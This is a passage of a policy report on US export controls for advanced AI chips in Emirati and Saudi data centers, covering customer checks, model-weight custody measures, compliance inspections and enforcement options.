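BIS also let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, provided they otherwise follow the export rules. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that BIS did not define the term. The operator of a Chinese-owned data center that already has the chips could claim to qualify.

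### Checking customers and their work

Operators can verify a customer's identity, screen the customer against government lists and watch for large training runs. Each check misses something that another may catch.

An identity check has to identify the customer's ultimate parent company, because the account holder may be a newly created subsidiary. BIS recommends checking who owns the customer, when it was incorporated and whether its business plausibly needs so many chips. It treats a refusal to disclose the parent's headquarters as a warning sign. A company can still conceal its ownership by having someone else hold the shares on its behalf, so the operator should also ask who is paying and who will receive the trained model.

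Screening is simpler. The operator compares the customer and its owners with the Entity List and the lists of sanctioned parties, and refuses any match. Screening misses every Chinese company that is not on a list, including new ones. BIS suggests checking whether a customer shares an address with a listed party, which may expose a careless front company.

The third check looks at the work itself. Training usually keeps a large block of chips busy for weeks, while the load from a chatbot tends to rise and fall with its users. An operator can often tell the two apart without reading the customer's data. It can also estimate the size of a run:

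total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Epoch AI's projections imply that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could perform about 5 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations per second at peak. If the terms required a report on any run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked, a run using all 200 megawatts at 40% of peak would reach the threshold in about six days. A customer renting a tenth of that capacity would need about 58 days, which would give an operator time to ask questions and intervene.

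A customer could stay under the threshold by splitting the work between accounts or cloud companies. Operators should therefore report the total use across all accounts under one parent company, and every operator in the region should report to the same body. The BIS guidance of May 2025 contains no provision for such reports, so a drafter would have to add one.

Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This would help a company that wants to report a customer but fears a lawsuit, though an operator that prefers to keep the customer could still choose not to report.

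### The Remote Access Security Act

A broader bill, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, would give the US government explicit power over renting by adding remote access to the activities that export control law covers, alongside exports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. American chips in Abu Dhabi would count if they are subject to US jurisdiction. The definition includes negligent as well as deliberate access, so it is wider than the knowledge test in the May 2025 statement.

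The bill applies only where the Commerce Secretary determines that a use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That is narrower than the description in Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), which said the bill would prohibit foreign entities from remotely accessing controlled items without a licence. BIS would still have to write the detailed rules, and would need to make them narrow because a Dubai hospital using a chatbot is also a foreign person connecting over a network.

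The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on the legislation tracker The Lobby. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators. The House bill has not become law, and the latest entry in PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, another tracker, still places it in that committee.

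The attempt in Congress to attach chip control bills to the annual defence policy act might give this bill another way to become law. But the new US rules on Chinese companies' access to overseas data centers, which Kok and colleagues reported in November, could supersede it.

### Whether the July 2026 rule let Chinese customers in

In Just Security's interpretation, the limits on Chinese remote use of Emirati data centers lapsed in July 2026 along with the licences that contained them. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reported that critics feared G42 could end up leasing its computing power to Beijing.

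Lawyers who have analysed the rule focus more on the restrictions that remain, such as the requirement that every end user be an approved entity. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advised exporters to check that each shipment meets this requirement, but did not discuss remote customers.

The scope of the exemption therefore depends on whether a remote customer counts as an "end user". If it does, G42 could not use the exemption for chips that it rents to any customer not on the list, whether a Chinese company or an Emirati bank. That would make the exemption almost useless to Core42, whose business is selling cloud services. BIS more likely used the term to mean the company that installs and runs the chips.

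On that reading, Just Security is largely right. The older controls still cover a Chinese customer that trains a model for military intelligence, if the operator knows about it. They generally don't cover an ordinary commercial customer, which a licence condition could have excluded regardless of purpose. G42 may still turn such customers away under its Microsoft contract or its own policies, so the loss of a legal limit doesn't prove that Chinese companies are renting the chips. BIS could settle the question by stating in the rule whether "end user" includes cloud customers and naming those it wants to exclude.

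### Data embassies

Foreign customers worry that a Gulf court or ministry might demand their data. A data embassy is meant to prevent this. The host state agrees that data in a particular facility will stay under the law of the state that owns the data, much as an embassy's files do. Estonia signed such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep backup copies of important state databases there. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law in April 2025 that would offer similar arrangements to foreign governments and companies.

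The arrangement settles whose courts can order an operator to hand over data. That could help a Gulf data center win a European ministry as a customer, but it doesn't change what each of the four roles can physically do. The landowner can still cut the electricity, and a dishonest operator can still copy whatever it can read. A treaty would not have protected Amazon's data centers from Iranian drones either.

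A data embassy also doesn't change the export rules for the chips inside it. US controls depend on the hardware, its users and its uses, and an agreement between Saudi Arabia and a third country can't waive them.

A badly drafted agreement could make customer checks harder. If the immunity covers account records and usage logs as well as the stored data, a tenant could lawfully keep auditors from learning who is using the chips. Suppliers should require the host to exclude those records from the immunity. They should also require the host to get their consent before offering another state a data embassy on American chips, because the host could otherwise grant one to China.

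## Keeping control of model weights stored abroad

A Gulf data center can hold model weights worth stealing even if all its customers are acceptable. If OpenAI serves its models from Abu Dhabi, copies of the weights will almost certainly be on machines there. Weight custody means control over where the weights are, who can decrypt them and who can copy them.

### Why serving a model abroad usually means sending its weights

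A provider running a model in Abu Dhabi loads a full copy of the weights onto the chips there and leaves it in place, because fetching the weights from abroad as needed would be too slow. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips read all of the weights, or a large share of them. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte. Fetching that file from Virginia over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but fetching even a twentieth of the file would take 40 seconds.

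A request to a model is tiny compared with the model's weights, so the request can be sent abroad instead of the weights. A ministry in Abu Dhabi could send its question to Frankfurt or Virginia and get the text back. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 50 milliseconds for the round trip to Frankfurt and about 115 for Virginia, and real networks take somewhat longer. Someone reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the delay, but it might be a problem for a voice assistant or a robot.

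Speed is therefore a weak reason for hosting most models in the Gulf. Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own argument was about how many people the site could reach. The stronger reason is that the chips and electricity will be there, and the chips can't serve OpenAI's models without the weights. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will match about two million H100s in computing power, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. Some customers also want their data to stay in the country.

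A supplier can still choose which models to run locally. It could send requests abroad for its most capable model, or for any model that only a few local customers need. It needs backup servers abroad anyway, because local sites can fail. In July 2026, Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March.

OpenAI's statement on its programme for foreign governments leaves room for this approach. The company promises to assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, and accepts that some advanced models may be incompatible with certain environments. An agreement could make this commitment firmer by requiring each new model's weights to stay out of the host country until the review is complete and a successor is close to release. Anyone who then stole the weights would get a model that was about to lose much of its value.

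### Four adversaries

Different custody measures stop different adversaries. An outside hacker breaks in over a network. An insider at the model's provider has legitimate access to some of the provider's systems. The operator may have administrator accounts on the machines. The host state can send police, pressure residents and cut the power.

| Measure | Outside hacker | Insider | Operator | Host state |
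|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage and transit | Stops theft of stored files | Little effect if the insider can use the key | Stops copying from drives | Protects machines that are switched off |
| Keys held in another country | Adds a second target to break into | Helps if two people must approve each use | Stops decryption of stored files | Stops it from forcing local staff to decrypt |
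| Attested hardware | Stops most attacks on the rest of the machine | Helps, unless the insider approves the software | Stops most administrators | Delays it |
| Cap on outgoing data | Slows theft greatly | Slows theft over the network | Works only if the operator can't change the cap | Little effect |
| Staff vetting | Removes some accomplices | Reduces the risk | Reduces the risk | Little effect against coercion |
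| Physical control | Stops most visits in person | Stops most removal of drives | Stops most staff | Delays it and raises the alarm |

### Encryption and keys

The provider encrypts the weights before they leave the United States and keeps them encrypted on the drives in Abu Dhabi. Someone who taps the cable or steals a drive gets data that looks like random numbers.

The provider must then protect the decryption key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a scrap of paper, while the weights it unlocks take up a terabyte. If the provider keeps the key in Abu Dhabi, police can order a local employee to produce it. The provider should therefore hold it in another country, in a device that can use the key without displaying it, and require two people to approve each release, which also makes theft harder for a single dishonest insider.

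If the key is held outside the UAE, machines in Abu Dhabi must fetch it from abroad whenever they restart. If a war cuts the cables, any machine that restarts will stay out of service. The UAE may reasonably ask for a second key inside the country to keep its public services running. A supplier could agree to that for an older model and refuse it for its best one.

The supplier can also end access by refusing the next request for the key. But a machine that is already running keeps its decrypted copy of the weights, so the provider's software should request renewed permission every few hours and erase that copy if none arrives.

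### Decrypting only inside attested hardware

A machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, which was the problem Microsoft had yet to solve in 2024. Chipmakers have since reduced the risk with confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a program and its data in a sealed environment that even the machine's administrator can't read. The processor encrypts data when it leaves this environment and decrypts it when it returns.

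The provider also needs to know that the environment is genuine before it sends the key. It finds out through a process called attestation:

1. The machine in Abu Dhabi starts the sealed environment and loads the provider's software into it.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The provider's key server, outside the country, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
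4. If both are correct, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that sealed environment can open.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the environment and begins to answer requests.

If an administrator at G42 changed the software to save a copy of the weights, its fingerprint would change too, and the server would withhold the key. The same check stops a hacker who has taken over the rest of the machine. An insider who can add programs to the approved list could bypass the check, so changes to the list also need two approvals.

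The approved software may still contain a flaw that leaks data, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The protection may also be incomplete on the chips the Gulf is buying. Nvidia first offered confidential computing on an AI chip with the H100, but it describes Vera Rubin, the successor to the GB300 generation, as its first system to extend it across a whole rack. Suppliers should check what a GB300 rack protects before they rely on it.

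Physical access is the most serious weakness. Chipmakers generally don't promise protection against someone who can take the server apart. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used inexpensive equipment connected to a server's memory to recover the secrets used for attestation. A host state controls the building and can hire good engineers and give them time. Attested hardware would delay it, perhaps long enough for the provider to notice and withdraw the key.

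### Limiting how much data can leave

The size of the weights helps the defender. A password or a design document fits in an email, but a large model takes time to move:

time to leave = size of the weights ÷ rate of outgoing data

The trillion-parameter model takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it out of the data center would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but 1,000 days under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day. By then, the developer would probably have released several better models, and its security staff would have had almost three years to notice the theft. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

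The cap is harder to apply to a working service, because the model's answers also have to leave the data center. A million users who each read 2,000 words a day receive about 12 gigabytes of text. A single cap on all outgoing data would therefore have to be at least 12 gigabytes a day, which would shorten the 1,000 days to 83. It would be better to cap logs, backups and administrative traffic at 1 gigabyte a day and send answers through a separate channel, which would check that the answers are ordinary text and limit how much each account receives.

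The cap must also apply to the site's total outgoing data, because a thousand servers, each allowed 1 gigabyte a day, could together send out the complete model in a day. The cap doesn't need to limit incoming data, so it needn't slow the delivery of a new model.

Whoever manages the equipment at the boundary can lift the cap, so it restrains an operator only if the provider manages that equipment. Some losses would escape even a well-run cap:

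- An employee can carry the weights out of the building. Memory cards the size of a fingernail hold a terabyte.
- A thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the 32-byte key.
- A host state that takes over the site may be able to run the model there without moving anything.
- A customer can train an imitation on the model's answers.

### Staff and buildings

OpenAI promises that no person or organisation will get access to its models or information systems without its direct approval. That is a sound rule for any foreign site, but the promise does not specify how OpenAI vets people before approving them.

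Vetting is unusually hard in the UAE because so many skilled workers come from elsewhere. Just Security cited an estimate that only about 15% of the country's AI talent was educated there, so background checks would have to cover many other countries. Foreign employees also need the host state's permission to stay, which gives the state some power over even honest ones. The provider can reduce the danger by having local technicians replace failed parts and maintain the cooling, while people outside the country approve software changes and the release of keys.

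Good vetting in Abu Dhabi is of limited use if the weights leak somewhere else. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common. Securing the weights also doesn't protect what engineers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain the methods behind a model, and some of those methods can be explained in a short conversation. A provider should therefore send as few of its research staff to the site as it can.

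The building needs its own defences. In a "vault within a vault" like the one Microsoft considered, the provider can put its own guards at the inner door, search people for drives as they leave and destroy failed drives on site. These measures would stop most insiders and most of the operator's staff. They wouldn't stop the police, but the guards could raise the alarm. If the machines erased their encryption keys when opened, the police could seize only encrypted files.

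War makes physical control harder. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July 2026, after a ceasefire collapsed. After a strike, a provider might have to let in firefighters and repair crews while its own guards evacuated. The terms should name who can order the machines wiped in an emergency. They should also require the machines to wipe themselves after a set time without contact.

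### The diffusion framework and its withdrawal

The United States first tried to control exports of model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The diffusion framework created a control on the weights of what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It covered only closed-weight models, whose developers haven't published the weights, because a licence requirement can't restrict a file that anyone can download.

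The framework also covered some model weights that companies trained abroad on American chips. If G42 had trained a large enough model in Abu Dhabi, it could have needed a US licence to send the weights to another country.

The AI diffusion rule also set security requirements for data centers storing advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) says companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. BIS allowed a year to comply with three paragraphs of the data center requirements, as its *Advanced Compute Resources* page shows.

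The Trump administration abandoned the framework before the first of these deadlines, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS formally removed most of the text on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that BIS never enforced the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists entry 4E091, the classification for weights, among the deletions.

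### What US law controls now

BIS therefore does not generally require a licence for model weights. Its rules on blacklisted parties and on weapons and military-intelligence uses probably still apply to closed weights, as they do to most unpublished American technology. But a developer would not normally need a licence to store the weights of its best model in Abu Dhabi.

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip shipments to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). On 12 June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic, requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign national access to the AI models Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States.

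According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and receives an answer never gets the model itself, so the provider has probably exported nothing. The department might reply that users can imitate a model from its answers. But the essay argues that, under export law, giving a finished program to foreigners in the United States isn't an export merely because they could laboriously work out its source code. The letter also applied to foreigners of every nationality, although a section it relied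 on concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The government has a stronger case when a company hands over weights. According to the essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the model's design together make up the whole working model. A letter forbidding a company to give G42 a copy would therefore avoid the main objection to the June order. It would still need a legal ground that fits the UAE, which is hard to describe as a hostile military-intelligence user after July's change of status.

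Such a letter could also cover a copy that had already left the United States. The June controls applied to transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, according to wording quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Similar wording would stop Microsoft from passing weights already in Abu Dhabi to G42.

But BIS cannot stop a transfer it doesn't know about, and no export rule appears to require developers to report moving weights to the Gulf. A general reporting duty would fix this without reviving the whole framework. A full licensing rule might face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

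The November 2026 rule might still make stolen weights somewhat harder to use. It requires a licence for chips when the exporter knows that a data center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The requirement applies worldwide, so it also closes much of the gap that July's rule left for remote customers in the UAE.

However, the threshold is too high to stop someone from running a stolen model. BIS set it at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of chip power, or about 760 H100s. The trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so a Chinese company could rent enough chips for more than 40 copies and stay below the threshold.

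Until BIS writes a rule for weights, drafters will have to put custody terms elsewhere. For Saudi Arabia, BIS can attach them to Humain's chip licences. G42 no longer needs such licences, so its terms would have to go in its contracts with American developers or in its entry on the approved list.

### Security levels and how well developers meet them

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from 2024. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research institute RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimated which attackers could manage each, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels by the attacker that each should withstand:

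- SL1 withstands amateurs.
- SL2 withstands professionals who look for easy targets.
- SL3 withstands criminal syndicates and many insiders.
- SL4 withstands routine operations by the most capable state hackers.
- SL5 could plausibly withstand those same states when the weights are their top priority.

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which security level they have reached. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said that developers' levels were not public, then gave a personal estimate. When Anthropic described its new protections in May 2025, it didn't claim that they would stop the most sophisticated states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach the top level, which suggests that American developers had not reached it.

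Work on the top security level is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is the first version of a detailed standard for data centers. Attackers are also improving. Nevo warned that AI models would increasingly help adversaries with fewer resources, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Smaller groups may now be able to defeat defenses that only a state could defeat in 2024.

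A security rating earned in California wouldn't carry over to Abu Dhabi, because the local government has lawful power over the building and the people in it. If a clause simply demanded SL5, probably no supplier could meet it. The terms should list particular measures, such as keys held outside the host country and a cap that the operator can't change, and require an independent team to try to defeat them. If a model would be dangerous in the hands of a determined state, its developer should keep the weights at home and answer requests from there.

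### What companies have disclosed about weights in the Gulf

Microsoft has disclosed more than the others, including that it runs its own enclave inside G42's buildings. But it doesn't appear to have said where it keeps the decryption keys, whether the enclave uses attested hardware, or how much data can leave it.

Microsoft's arrangement may eventually cover only a small part of the UAE's capacity. G42 told CSIS that it wanted to build 10 to 100 times more than its agreement with Microsoft provided for, alone or with other partners.

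Stargate UAE is the most important of those projects. EnterpriseAM, citing a press release, reports that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, which is better evidence about the operator than the unsigned online list. OpenAI should therefore have a say in who gets administrator accounts, even though G42 will probably own the chips.

In its statement on security, OpenAI promises "hardware-backed security", strong cryptography and defences against insiders. These could include attestation and keys held abroad, but OpenAI doesn't say so. The statement covers OpenAI's programme for all countries and doesn't mention the UAE or where OpenAI will keep the weights.

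Humain's announcements are about chips and megawatts, not custody of model weights. Custody matters little for the open-source models Humain plans to offer, because anyone can download them. It will matter if xAI or Humain's unnamed American customer runs a closed model on Humain's machines, and none of the three appears to have published custody terms for that case.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details of a site's defences could help a thief. But a company could safely disclose which country holds the keys and whether the local operator can change the cap on outgoing data.

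## Checking compliance and responding to a breach

G42 and Humain have promised to keep Huawei equipment out of their data centers and to limit what Chinese customers do there. To find out whether they keep those promises, BIS or an auditor has to collect evidence at the sites. If the evidence shows a breach, BIS needs a response that still works once the chips are running.

### What an inspector can check

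BIS inspects foreign buyers through end-use checks. An official visits the buyer to confirm that it is reliable, that it uses the goods as declared and that it meets any licence conditions, according to the International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*. The visit can come before or after shipment. At a data center, the official could draw on several kinds of evidence:

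| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Chips that have left the site | Misuse of chips that are still there |
| Site visit | Chinese equipment, weak locks, unexpected staff | Remote customers, and anything the operator moved beforehand |
| Power use | A large undeclared hall, or chips that are switched off | A few hundred missing chips |
| Customer records | Who pays, and how much computing each account uses | Customers that hide their real owners |
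| Location signals | Chips that answer from too far away or stop answering | Who is using a chip, and for what |

Power readings are cheap to collect but reveal only large changes in the number of chips. At the 3.1 kilowatts per chip implied by Humain's October plan, 35,000 chips draw about 108 megawatts. Removing 350 of them would cut that by 1.1 megawatts, which ordinary changes in the workload would hide. An undeclared hall of 10,000 chips would add 31 megawatts, which the operator would struggle to explain.

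Customer records need repeated checks because tenants change after the chips arrive. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, describes a Singapore company, Megaspeed, that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The company has a complex ownership structure that may have ties to China. C4ADS wants checks on end users to continue after the sale.

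Employees may notice things that a visiting inspector would miss. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who tell BIS about illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). Foreign engineers in the Gulf would take a larger risk than most by reporting, because the host government can expel them. The security terms should let them contact BIS directly and forbid the operator from punishing them for it.

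### How many chips to count

Suppose a data center has received 35,000 chips and someone has removed 350 of them, or 1%. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's shipping records and asks to see each chip. The chance of finding at least one gap is about 95%:

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(chips checked) = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

At five minutes per chip, checking 300 chips would take one person 25 hours. The total number of chips hardly matters, so 300 checks would work almost as well at a site with 350,000 chips if 1% were missing. Small thefts are much harder to catch. If only 35 of the 35,000 chips were missing, the same check would have a 26% chance of finding a gap, and the inspector would have to examine about 2,900 chips for a 95% chance.

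The calculation assumes the inspector picks chips one by one. Nvidia's GB300 systems hold 72 chips in a rack, so it would be quicker to pick four racks from the records and count all 288 chips. But if a thief had taken five whole racks out of about 486, those four picks would have only about a 4% chance of including a stolen one.

Operators can also borrow chips from another site for the day of the visit. Inspectors should therefore arrive at short notice and count the chips at related sites at the same time. They should also read each chip's built-in identity, because a printed serial number is easy to copy. A missing chip is only a reason to investigate, since it may be away for repair.

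Even a perfect count of the chips would not detect misuse. If G42 rented all 35,000 to a front for a Chinese developer, every chip would still be in its rack, so an inspector would find none missing whether they checked 300 or all 35,000.

Sampling customer records would help a little more. If the front company used 1% of the computing time, a random sample of 300 hours of chip use would have a 95% chance of including some of its work. But the inspector would still have to recognise the customer as a front, and a larger sample wouldn't help with that if the company's paperwork were convincing.

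### What BIS can do in the UAE

According to an undated Bureau of Industry and Security page, the bureau's UAE export control officer is based in Dubai and its officers have regional responsibilities, so this officer probably has to conduct inspections in other countries too.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). If all 25 had been there throughout fiscal year 2025, each would have done about 65 checks, covering every kind of controlled goods. The annual report gives no figure for the UAE or for data centers.

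Kessler told Congress that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The administration asked for enough money to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and increase the number of officials overseas from 25 to 65. Even that might not be enough, since Kessler thought the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

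One officer could count 300 chips in a week, but reviewing thousands of customer accounts every few months, at sites across the Gulf, would need a team that includes accountants and cloud engineers.

BIS can still visit G42 after the July 2026 rule, because post-shipment checks don't depend on a licence. But with the licence conditions gone, its officer has fewer specific promises to check. In August two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion. They also asked which changes in Emirati conduct had persuaded the department that the risk had fallen (Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office, 2026). They requested a reply by 2 September, and none appears to be public.

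Private auditors could do some of the compliance checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026) suggests that BIS could accredit them, though no such system exists yet. Auditors could also direct a video tour of the site, which is cheaper than a visit, but Avellar warns that an operator could stage the scene or use AI to fake the footage. BIS should choose the auditor even if G42 or Humain pays, because an auditor who depends on the operator for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

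### Checking location by signal

A chip can help show where it is by answering a timed message, or ping. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it as it would for attestation, and the server measures how long the answer takes.

Signals in a fibre-optic cable cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a request from a server in Abu Dhabi within 5 milliseconds, it must be less than 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 60 milliseconds. A slow answer is weaker evidence of location because a busy network can delay it. A fast answer doesn't rule out part of southern Iran, which is also within 500 kilometres of Abu Dhabi.

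CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, recommends pings backed by physical inspections as the most robust and practical method. It expects the cost to be feasible but "non-trivial", and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. One shortcoming, which Avellar points out, is that pings reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Someone who extracted a chip's secret, as the TEE.fail researchers did with server processors, might also be able to answer its pings from a decoy.

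Location pings are better at detecting smuggled chips than remote use, which is the main worry in the Gulf. If a company in Shenzhen remotely uses a chip in Abu Dhabi, a ping will still correctly show that the chip is in Abu Dhabi.

The tools needed to check compliance are only partly available. Nvidia has developed software that can estimate a chip's location, but customers choose whether to install it. G42 is testing its own monitoring system, which is also voluntary. CSET thinks a third party certified by BIS should run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. G42 clearly has such a conflict when it monitors itself.

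The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in March 2026, would require some form of checking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the claim.

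The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item published by Senator Jim Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills that senators hoped to attach to the annual defence act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures on 3 December. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three bills. These are probably the same three listed in July, but the final text was still to come.

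The committee's version may change less than its supporters hope. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a clause that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The definition includes "periodic on-site audits", so the department could comply without requiring any pings. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits could be announced in advance, which would give operators time to prepare. If the president signs the bill this month, the requirement might not start until December 2027, eight months after G42's approval is due to expire.

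### Responding to a breach

BIS usually responds to suspected violations with a warning letter. In fiscal year 2025 it sent 455 of them and completed 53 administrative cases, with $108 million in civil penalties. A warning is appropriate for a late inventory or an incomplete customer file. It does the recipient little harm, so its effect depends on whether the recipient expects tougher action to follow.

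The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that this was too little to deter violations. Peters runs export enforcement at BIS and was asking for stronger powers, but the argument holds for many breaches of security terms. BIS could fine a company up to $35 million for illegally selling 350 chips at $50,000 each. But if an operator hid a customer's identity, BIS might struggle to tie the offence to a large transaction. The maximum fine could then be about $374,000, which is trivial for a company like G42.

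BIS imposed the statutory maximum penalty, $252 million, on Applied Materials in February 2026 over chipmaking equipment sent to a company on the Entity List. Applied Materials is an American company, and US courts can reach most of its business. Collecting from a foreign state's company would be harder unless it had assets in the United States. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison, but they would have to get an Emirati or Saudi suspect into an American court for trial.

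The other responses lose force at different rates once the chips are in place:

| Response | Before the chips ship | Once the chips are running |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Can delay approval | Weak unless more chips are due |
| Fine | Adds to the cost of the deal | The same legal limit, but the chips may already have earned more |
| Halted deliveries | Stops the project | Limits growth and leaves existing chips working |
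| Loss of approval | Brings back the licence requirement | Affects new chips and some transfers |
| Entity List | Can cut off many American suppliers | Also makes repairs and software support difficult |
| Withdrawal of a hosted model | Nothing to withdraw yet | Works within minutes if the provider controls the service |
| Remote shutdown of chips | Buyer must accept it in the design | Not an ordinary feature of Nvidia's chips |

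Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have them. A switch that BIS could use would also attract hackers, who could shut down a hospital's computers as well as an offender's. A supplier can get some of the same control by keeping the administrator accounts or the decryption keys for its models. Withholding these would stop OpenAI's service in Abu Dhabi, but G42 could still wipe the machines and run a published model on them.

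Withholding maintenance works more slowly. Chips fail, and American companies may not repair equipment they know was illegally exported or transferred. An operator with 35,000 chips could use some as spare parts and keep most of the others running for years.

### Delivering in stages

BIS could approve 35,000 chips at once or in seven batches of 5,000, with an inspection before each new batch. If it found a serious breach after the second batch, it could withhold 25,000 chips, or 71% of the order. If it had already let all 35,000 ship, it could threaten to withhold only later orders.

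Staging deliveries may leave the recipient paying for a half-empty building while officials argue. The terms should give BIS a deadline for each inspection, perhaps 30 days, that starts when the operator has provided full access. Starting it earlier would reward an operator for stalling. The last batch is always a problem because the supplier has no later batch in the order to withhold. The supplier can hold back part of the order for a year, but after that it has to rely on the partner wanting the next generation of chips.

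BIS can also tie batches to promises that take time to carry out. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* (2025) proposed making continued access conditional on limiting Gulf investment in Chinese AI companies and replacing some Chinese cloud services. One of its examples was TAMM, an Emirati government platform that ran on Tencent Cloud. BIS could release a third batch, for instance, once the government moved TAMM to another provider.

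The United States had an arrangement with G42 similar to staged delivery, but gave it up in July 2026 after a first batch probably far smaller than the 35,000 chips the licence allowed.

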